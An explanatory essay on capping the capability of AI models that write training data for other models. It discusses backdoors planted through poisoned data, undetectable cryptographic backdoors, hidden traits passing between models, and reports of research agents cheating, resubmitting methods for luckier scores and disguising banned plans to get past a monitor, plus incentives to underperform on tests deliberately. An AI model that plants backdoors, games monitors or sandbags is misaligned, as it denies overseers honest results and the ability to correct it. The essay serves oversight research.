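Such a comparison needs a good baseline. In the sabotage audit, even the harmless models misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5, so two of the saboteurs' scores didn't stand out. Comparing the student before and after the latest round of lessons also would not reveal a fault it already had, such as one planted by an earlier teacher.

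### From behaviour back to the data

Researchers usually trace a behaviour back to the data by looking for the examples that caused it. In subliminal learning, no single example appears to cause the behaviour, so Hu and colleagues ask which written instruction would best explain the dataset as a whole.

Let x be a question in the dataset, y the teacher's answer and s a possible instruction. The researchers look for the s that makes the teacher's answers most likely, which means minimising

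L(s) = −average of log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability that the original model gives to the answer when it has instruction s. If the teacher was that same model with a secret instruction s*, then over enough data

L(s) = constant + average of D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s)).

D is the distance Cachin used to define secure steganography, so it is smallest when s produces the same answers as s*. The secret instruction s* therefore fits the data best, and under mild conditions no other instruction fits as well.

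Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the SALVE method first tunes a list of numbers that acts on the model like an instruction. It then has the model put that instruction into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teachers that each preferred one of four animals. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the method's closest predecessor and none for seven other techniques. The safety team could run this kind of check on the internal model's lessons before training any student on them.

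SALVE also found the animal in datasets that had barely affected students under the usual training. The preference appeared when the researchers trained those students differently. So even if one student passes its tests, the same data may still be unsafe for a student trained another way.

The method was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its activations instead of by an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search found an instruction that named the animal but selected a blander one that fitted the data better. These runs are probably closer to the laboratory's situation, because a real teacher's dispositions would come from its training and might not be describable in a few sentences.

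SALVE did better on existing preference data that another method had filtered to make students flattering or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one run in three produced an instruction that revealed the trait. SALVE almost never raised a false alarm on randomly chosen data.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether a few bad lessons would do much harm among millions of good ones. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

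One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the researchers taught a Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

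This is bad news for auditing by sample. Suppose that 250 of the internal model's 10 million lessons are bad, and that the team reads 10,000 at random. The probability that it sees at least one bad lesson is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

To raise this 22% chance to 95%, the team would have to read about 120,000 lessons and recognise any bad one on sight. If reviewers spot only half of the bad lessons they read, the 22% falls to about 12%. The odds get worse as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues' largest training run would have contained about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. A sample of 10,000 of them would include a poisoned document only 1.6% of the time.

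Having a trusted model screen every document looks more promising. A filter that caught 90% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 25, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. But the experiments simulate an outsider who can slip in only a limited number of documents. A teacher that writes the whole dataset could plant many more, in forms the filter doesn't recognise.

The backdoors in these experiments were simple, and the researchers did not test whether they would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model from English to German. No one knows how many documents it would take to plant something subtle, such as occasional sabotage in a much larger model.

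### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

More careful inspection doesn't always help, and cryptography explains why. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company delivers the model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into x′ and reverse the decision. If +1 means approval and −1 means rejection, the backdoored model h̃ satisfies

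h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model h noticeably better than by guessing:

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≈ 0.

A test is "efficient" if its running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. The definition doesn't limit how capable the test's designer can be. So where the theorem applies, the overseers gain nothing from being more capable than the model they are examining.

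Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The first applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, when examiners can only query it. The company adds a part that takes over the output whenever the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. But someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

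The second result holds even against an examiner who sees all the weights and the training data. Here the company trains the model properly on the bank's own data but tampers with the random numbers used to build it. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, either problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or the planted clique problem (finding a tightly connected group of points hidden in a random graph). It covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept because developers usually train a network's random starting weights further, and the researchers don't know whether the backdoor could survive that.

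### Whether the theorem covers a student trained on text

In both results, the attacker builds the model or controls its random numbers, whereas the teacher only supplies text. The theorem therefore does not show that a teacher could plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model by writing lessons. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

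That distinction weakens if the same AI also works on the training process. Treutlein and colleagues report that Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code and help assess new models. A teacher with all these jobs might be able to tamper with more than the text. The safety team could guard against this by generating the random numbers itself and having a trusted party check the training code.

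*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) addresses poisoned training data. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, then training that installs the rule is also a way of learning it. If the attacker used 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind could repeat the training and recover the rule. An attacker could not install a rule this way if no efficient method could learn it from examples.

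Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The models learned to distinguish triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the answer depended on the remainder when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. The models largely memorised their training examples, but on new lists both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

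The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a safety team has none if the public model has never misbehaved in testing. Kaneko therefore also had a search method propose likely triggers and used the model's own responses to label them. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight separate strings, though it often needed about three times as much data, and it mostly failed at ten strings. The search was also given the bad response to look for, which a real safety team might not know.

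The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training text to the secret rule, beyond drawing it from the same kind of inputs on which the backdoor will operate. A teacher that writes or selects lessons could do this. The elephant experiment, in which Long and Paulo chose random numbers by their expected effect on a student, suggests that such choices can have a strong effect. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has tailored text this way to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to find. Text-trained students are therefore in a better position than the theorem alone would suggest, but nobody has shown that overseers can always find what a teacher has planted.

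Overseers can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running a classifier on many slightly altered copies of an input and averaging the results, which works if the trigger changes the input only by a small, known amount. Further training on clean data may also help, as it did with the German backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also recommend monitoring models in use, since they assume overseers may never be certain what training has put into them. They consider monitoring, data auditing and model auditing all significantly underdeveloped.

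### When AI models design the training

Strong models already design other models' training while people choose how to judge the results. The clearest public case is the August 2026 study of automated researchers, which first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

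Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train one fault out of a small open model. The ten faults were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), obedience to instructions hidden in documents, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents had up to 48 hours to improve their methods.

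The agents planned the student's training, but the researchers blocked their most direct way to influence it. No method could use training data written by the agents or by any larger model, and about three quarters of the methods used the student's own outputs instead. The agents therefore had little chance to hide anything in text they wrote, though they still decided how to produce and select the examples.

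For each safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the student's original score and a perfect score the training closed, a calculation similar to PGR. They combined the benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, the m-th root of the product of the m shares. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one test. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

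For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, after up to eight hours' work each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human ideas. That contrast overstates the agents' advantage, because their best deception method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

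The researchers took precautions against gaming, which had been a problem in Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong project. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly harmed the student's general ability, whatever its safety score. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the paper matched the code.

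A further review of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, and the monitoring relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions this way.

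In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples. At two minutes each, one person could read them all in 80 hours, so a safety team wouldn't have to rely on a sample. Datasets this small could make a capable teacher's work much easier to check, if people can recognise a bad example.

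The study shows that people can use strong models to correct faults they know how to measure. This approach offers less protection against a fault that nobody has thought to test for, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways such training could go wrong. Without a test for the fault, the agents would have no score to improve and the safety team would have no result to warn them. Good results on the ten known faults might then add to the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

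## What a cap could limit, how it would be measured and what it would cost

Tests of the student can miss a fault that nobody thought to look for, so a laboratory may still want to limit the teacher. It could cap the teacher's overall capability or its lead in capability over its overseers. It could also limit the subjects the teacher covers, the kind of output it supplies, how closely related it is to the student, or how much control it has over what the student learns.

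### Limits on what the teacher can do

The simplest rule sets a maximum score on some broad test and bars any model above it from teaching. This reduces influence that depends on the teacher's skill, such as flaws too subtle for the overseers to recognise, or lessons based on a prediction of how one particular student will respond. It doesn't stop preferences from passing between related models, which happens even when the teacher is quite weak. Nor does it stop a teacher from hiding information with a scheme that needs only an ordinary language model and a shared key. Because the test is broad, the rule could also bar a model from teaching arithmetic because it had become too good at writing software.

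A limit on the teacher's lead over its overseers fits the argument for a cap better than a general limit does. The permitted lead could differ between tasks, as the Elo results suggest it should. This limit reduces the same kinds of influence and has the same gaps, and the overseers would still miss errors they share with the teacher. It is harder to apply, because someone has to measure how well the overseers detect flaws.

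The laboratory could also let the internal model teach only subjects that the team can check, such as programming with thorough tests. One existing technique would make this fairly easy. Lambert describes training in which several specialist teachers, one for maths and another for code, say, score the same student. For a prompt s, the student minimises

Σₖ wₖ(s) × D(student ‖ teacher k),

where D measures how far the student's output probabilities are from those of teacher k, and the weights wₖ(s) add up to 1. To confine a teacher to its subject, the laboratory would set its weight to zero everywhere else. This keeps the teacher's errors and planted flaws out of subjects like ethics, where the team would struggle to spot them. It doesn't keep the teacher's dispositions out, because students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned from maths problems alone. Lambert adds that a specialist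 may be an earlier checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from the training run, so it can be a very close relative of the student.

### Limits on how it teaches

If the internal model supplies only yes-or-no labels, it can hide far less information. By the earlier estimates, the upper limit for 10,000 items falls from millions of bits to about 800. The team also no longer has to worry about the student picking up the internal model's writing style. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student's writing reveals which of several models taught it. Shared words and phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but students copied the grammatical patterns their teachers used most, which few human readers would notice.

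Labels still pass on a consistent bias, and labels that come with probabilities may also pass on information unrelated to the examples being labelled. *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, a 2023 study of privacy in distillation, found that a teacher's predictions on one set of examples could reveal whether a quite different example had been in the teacher's training data, and that the student picked up this information from the predictions alone.

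Training a student on the teacher's full output probabilities gives the teacher the most influence and leaves overseers with the least to read. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher a backdoor and had it score a clean student's own answers, including the trigger in some prompts. The student learned to behave harmfully when it saw the trigger. It refused harmful prompts without the trigger more often than before, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Clipping the teacher's signal delayed the effect in some cases but did not reliably prevent it. However, the attack needed both a backdoored teacher and poisoned prompts, so a safety team that wrote the prompts itself could have kept the trigger out.

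A limit on kinship would require the teacher and student to come from unrelated base models. This would remove most subliminal transfer, but the teacher could still influence the student through the meaning or style of its text. The limit might also leave a laboratory with only the teacher's text and labels to train on. Lambert notes that training on output probabilities often requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and unrelated models frequently have different ones.

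Finally, the laboratory could let the teacher answer questions but not choose them. That would stop the teacher from influencing the student through selection, as when dropping some random numbers made a student fond of elephants, but the teacher could still influence it through its answers. It is unclear how much this limit would worsen the training. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations in late 2026, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test is similar to designing a lesson, so people may still be better at planning a curriculum. But Anthropic's automated researchers did better than experienced people at designing training against known faults, where they had a score to improve.

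### A measure for the teacher

A rule about kinship or output is easy to verify, at least for someone inside the laboratory. A rule about capability needs a number, and the best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

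P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Even if h were exact, it might be the wrong number for a cap. With β set to 1 for simplicity, a teacher with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. If the curve keeps its shape, the teacher also succeeds 5% of the time on tasks of 304 hours, nearly eight working weeks. The 80% rate matters to a laboratory that wants dependable lessons, but a teacher trying to slip one very clever flaw past its overseers has thousands of attempts, so a 5% success rate is enough.

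Measurements of h are imprecise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. This is because a test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A 24-hour cap would fall well inside that range, so nobody could tell whether the model complied.

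The choice of tasks also affects the measurement. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for the same models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 32 minutes. A three-hour cap would therefore have allowed GPT-5 to teach under the old task set but not under the new one.

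Overseers would particularly like to know what a teacher can work out without writing its reasoning down, since they can't read reasoning that stays inside the model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tried to measure this in September 2026. The model had nearly perfect scores on ten of the available benchmarks, and its estimated time horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, and assuming the model would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

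### The measurements of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand. If they are right, the task length grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), and a regulator who reviewed a cap annually would be working with badly outdated numbers.

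The longer tasks make saturation less of a problem, but models' abilities are still uneven across tasks. In the same update, according to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same week, reports that agents working unaided inside the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models tried real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two of them held the top places on its capability index.

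How far ahead a model seems to be therefore depends heavily on how it is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with the success of agents in real work at two companies. At 80% reliability, he put the real horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after making some adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert who knows the project finishes much faster. Even so, a cap set at a given number of hours would admit very different teachers depending on whether it was measured on benchmarks or in real work.

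Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because nobody has a scale on which each step means the same amount of ability. If he is right, a rule that the teacher may not be ahead of its overseers at all is still meaningful, since it only requires ranking them. A rule that permits a lead of a certain size is harder to apply, because it requires such a scale. Elo ratings partly solve this problem, since a 400-point lead corresponds to a definite win rate in a given game. But each rating applies to only one game, and neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's index includes the game of hiding a flaw in a lesson.

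### Reasons to score badly

Most tests reward a high score, but under a cap, a model that scores too high is disqualified as a teacher. A model with the goal of influencing its students would therefore have a reason to underperform deliberately. The laboratory would also have an incentive to keep the score low, and could do so without falsifying results by testing the model with poor tools or a small budget.

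When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that it also caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both safeguards may stop working, because they depend on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning and on the company answering candidly. Training can often recover a hidden ability, as the password experiments showed, but only if somebody can supply or recognise good answers.

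Instead of testing the teacher, a regulator could limit something that a model can't fake, such as its size. Size turns out to be a poor stand-in for ability. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are positive constants fitted to experiments. A laboratory that is not allowed to raise N can raise D instead and, up to a point, match the loss of a larger model.

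A fixed limit on total training compute would close that loophole, but it would admit more capable teachers every year if better methods get more ability out of the same computing power. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

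### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Small students sometimes gain nothing from the strongest teachers, and in those cases a cap would sacrifice little performance. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match their teachers' output probabilities. As teachers got better, students improved at first, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse.

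In an example with invented numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 might produce a student with a loss of 2.7, 0.1 worse than its own. A better teacher, at 2.4, is harder to imitate, so the student falls 0.2 short and reaches 2.6. The best teacher, at 2.2, is harder still to imitate, so the student falls 0.5 short and reaches only 2.7. A cap that excluded only the best teacher would still let the student reach 2.6, but one that also excluded the middle teacher would raise the student's loss by 0.1.

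The real experiments showed the same mechanism. The distance between student and teacher always grew as the teacher improved. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for longer worked as well as a larger one with equal loss. An earlier study, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), aimed to calculate the best teacher's size from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat size as a special case and say that the difference in learning capacity matters, meaning both what a model can represent and how well training can find it. The 2023 study also made each student by deleting some of its teacher's weights. This is convenient, but traits pass most easily between closely related models, such as a teacher and a student that inherits its weights.

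Reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared small models trained on long reasoning, or on a large teacher's reasoning, with the same models trained on simpler material. It calls the difference in results the learnability gap, which is negative when the stronger material is worse for the student. Small models that had not been trained to follow instructions had more trouble with the stronger material than those that had. Small models that specialised in maths usually had less trouble than general ones. What the student already knows therefore seems to matter, and a cap would hold back a well-prepared student more than a novice.

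None of this shows that a cap should be set at the overseers' level. The best teacher for a particular student need not be the safest, because safety depends on what the overseers can check. A student model of 100 billion parameters might learn best from a teacher far too capable for its safety team to check. The experiments also stop at 12.6 billion parameters and measure how well a student predicts ordinary web text, so they provide little evidence about what a student could learn from a superintelligence.

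### Students that exploit a flawed teacher

A weaker teacher has another drawback, because the student may learn its flaws too well. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 conference paper, calls this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. The researchers needed a known truth to compare against, so they treated one model, the oracle, as the truth. A teacher learned imperfectly from the oracle, and a student learned from the teacher. Past a certain point, the student could keep getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle.

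This happened when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's examples. Fresh examples written during training largely prevented it, and so did more varied prompts. The researchers could also detect the problem during training, because the student's improvement stopped following its usual smooth curve. A safety team might use that as a warning sign, though nobody seems to have tried it on a full-sized model.

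The advice on teacher hacking is to give the student a steady supply of varied, fresh lessons. This helps if the teacher is merely imperfect, but it could also make the student a more faithful copy of a teacher with a bad disposition. Dong and colleagues found that a larger number of different examples passed on a teacher's hidden trait more strongly and more exactly. No experiment seems to have measured both effects together.

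### Where a cap would still cost ability

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. This suggests that a cap on the teacher would take more of the laboratory's time and money but wouldn't lower the best performance the student could eventually reach. They recommend distillation if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. An older model meets the second condition because it already exists. A teacher trained from scratch for one student, just to satisfy a rule about kinship, wouldn't meet it, and by their figures the laboratory would do better to train that student directly.

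This consolation applies only where there is enough ordinary text to learn from. On research-level mathematics or very large software projects, the best solutions may all come from a model, and a student barred from learning from that model would then have nothing else to imitate. According to Lambert, synthetic data became really useful only with teachers of GPT-4's class, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough to write or supervise training data. So a cap could be set too low for useful teaching.

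Some students can learn without a stronger teacher. A student can learn by trial and error when a program can check its answers. In self-distillation, another technique that Lambert describes, the teacher is the student itself, given extra information such as the result of running its code. The software company Cursor used a version of this to train its coding model Composer 2.5. The model reviewed its own work against a list of common bugs, and the resulting feedback guided further training. Such a teacher has no more underlying ability than its student, so it would meet almost any capability cap that the student met. But because the teacher and student are the same model, any bad habit the student already has could survive or grow stronger.

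### The pressure against a cap

In a survey published in November 2026, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, when asked about staff, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical and concerned assistants, not teachers, but the answers suggest that people at a laboratory would be reluctant to accept a rule that took the strongest model away from part of their work.

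METR's findings about Anthropic give a rough idea of how much progress a company would lose without AI help. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the company's progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier pace and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to its use of AI. Without AI, Anthropic would then have moved at about 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old pace, losing about 0.7 years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. METR stresses that its estimate is uncertain and would not be surprised by a true pace of 1.3 or 3. A teacher cap would slow progress much less than this, because researchers could still use the strongest model to write code and analyse results. But if only one company adopted a cap, it would bear the whole slowdown, while everyone would share the benefit of safer models.

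Competition also makes a cap hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, and it would also apply to details of which models teach which. Several of the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so the public had no scores for them. Grammatical patterns of the kind Wadhwa and colleagues found might help investigators identify a teacher above the cap, but only if they had samples of its writing, which they would not have for an unreleased model.

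The most awkward question for a cap may be what counts as teaching. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's agents wrote code and ran experiments but rarely did high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a change by November. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea, but for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In one case, a researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. An assistant can influence the next model this way without writing any lessons, so a cap limited to written lessons would miss that influence. Extending the cap to every suggestion would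 amount to a ban on AI help with research.

### A cap is not a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading laboratories to slow development of new models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A slowdown and a teacher cap both restrain powerful models, but a laboratory could adopt either without the other.

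A teacher cap limits what a laboratory does with a model it already has, whereas a slowdown limits how quickly more capable models are built. Under a cap alone, the laboratory in the running example could train a far larger internal model next month and sell access to it, as long as that model did not teach other models. The cap would therefore do nothing about the dangers of the strong model itself, such as an escape or an attack on other people's computers. Under a slowdown alone, the laboratory could stop all work on a successor and still have its present internal model write every lesson for the public one.

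A strict cap would probably slow the frontier as well, because leading models learn partly from other models' output. The slowdown would give overseers time to improve their tools. If the cap limited how far a teacher's capability could exceed its overseers', the permitted capability could then rise. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which does the same in turn. It has asked for rules that would make companies report their progress towards this. If the reports also included which models taught which, a cap would be easier to enforce.

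### Three choices for the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory needs 10,000 training examples for its public model. It could let an older model write them freely. It could have its strongest internal model only mark the public model's own answers as good or bad. Or it could let the strongest model write the examples freely and have the safety team audit them by checking samples, using critics, paraphrasing the examples and testing the public model.

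The numbers in the comparison below are invented for illustration. One unit of damage is the harm from one ordinary bad lesson. The older teacher makes the most mistakes, but the team catches most of them. The strongest model makes few mistakes, and they are hard to catch. The last column shows the extra damage if the teacher hides a bad aim.

| Choice | Ordinary mistakes that get through | Extra damage from a hidden bad aim |
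|---|---|---|
| Older teacher writing freely | 40 | 50 |
| Strongest model giving labels only | 30 | 100 |
| Strongest model writing freely, with audits | 28 | 1,000 |

Let q be the probability that the teacher has such an aim, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both models. The expected damage is then 40 + 50q for the older teacher, 30 + 100q for labels and 28 + 1,000q for free writing by the strongest model. Free writing is best if q is below about 0.2%, labels are best between that and 20%, and the older teacher is best above 20%.

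The student's ability should also count. If the laboratory thinks the better lessons are worth as much as avoiding 20 bad ones, the third expression becomes 8 + 1,000q, and free writing is the best option as long as q is below about 2.4%. The result is very sensitive to q, which two sensible people on the same safety team could easily put at 0.1% and 5%. It is also sensitive to the figure of 1,000, which assumes that the audits work reasonably well. If the strongest model planted a backdoor that the audits couldn't find, the true figure might be much higher.

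Labels have an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that they can be applied to the student's own work. A student that learns only from finished lessons never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and one mistake tends to lead to another. In the theory that Lambert cites, the damage from such mistakes can grow with the square of an answer's length, but only in proportion to the length if the teacher corrects what the student itself wrote. Making an answer ten times as long could therefore multiply the damage by 100 without such correction, but only by 10 with it. Lambert offers this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. The theory also assumes that the teacher shows the student what it should have done at each step, which gives the student more information than a single mark at the end.

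Labels can't reward what the student never does. Suppose the public model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so for about 98.4% of these problems the strongest model has no correct answer to approve. Written lessons would help far more here, and so might an older teacher that solves such problems half the time.

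The figure of 50 for the older teacher would be too low if that teacher were an earlier version of the public model. An old model built on a different base model would be safer, if it is still good enough to teach.

The laboratory could choose differently for each kind of task. It could let the strongest model write programs, which tests can check, but have it only label answers in subjects where the student already succeeds fairly often. It could use the older model, whose reasoning the team can follow, for advice on ethical dilemmas. The strongest model should still come from a different base model than the student, because the student can pick up its traits from programs as well as from advice.
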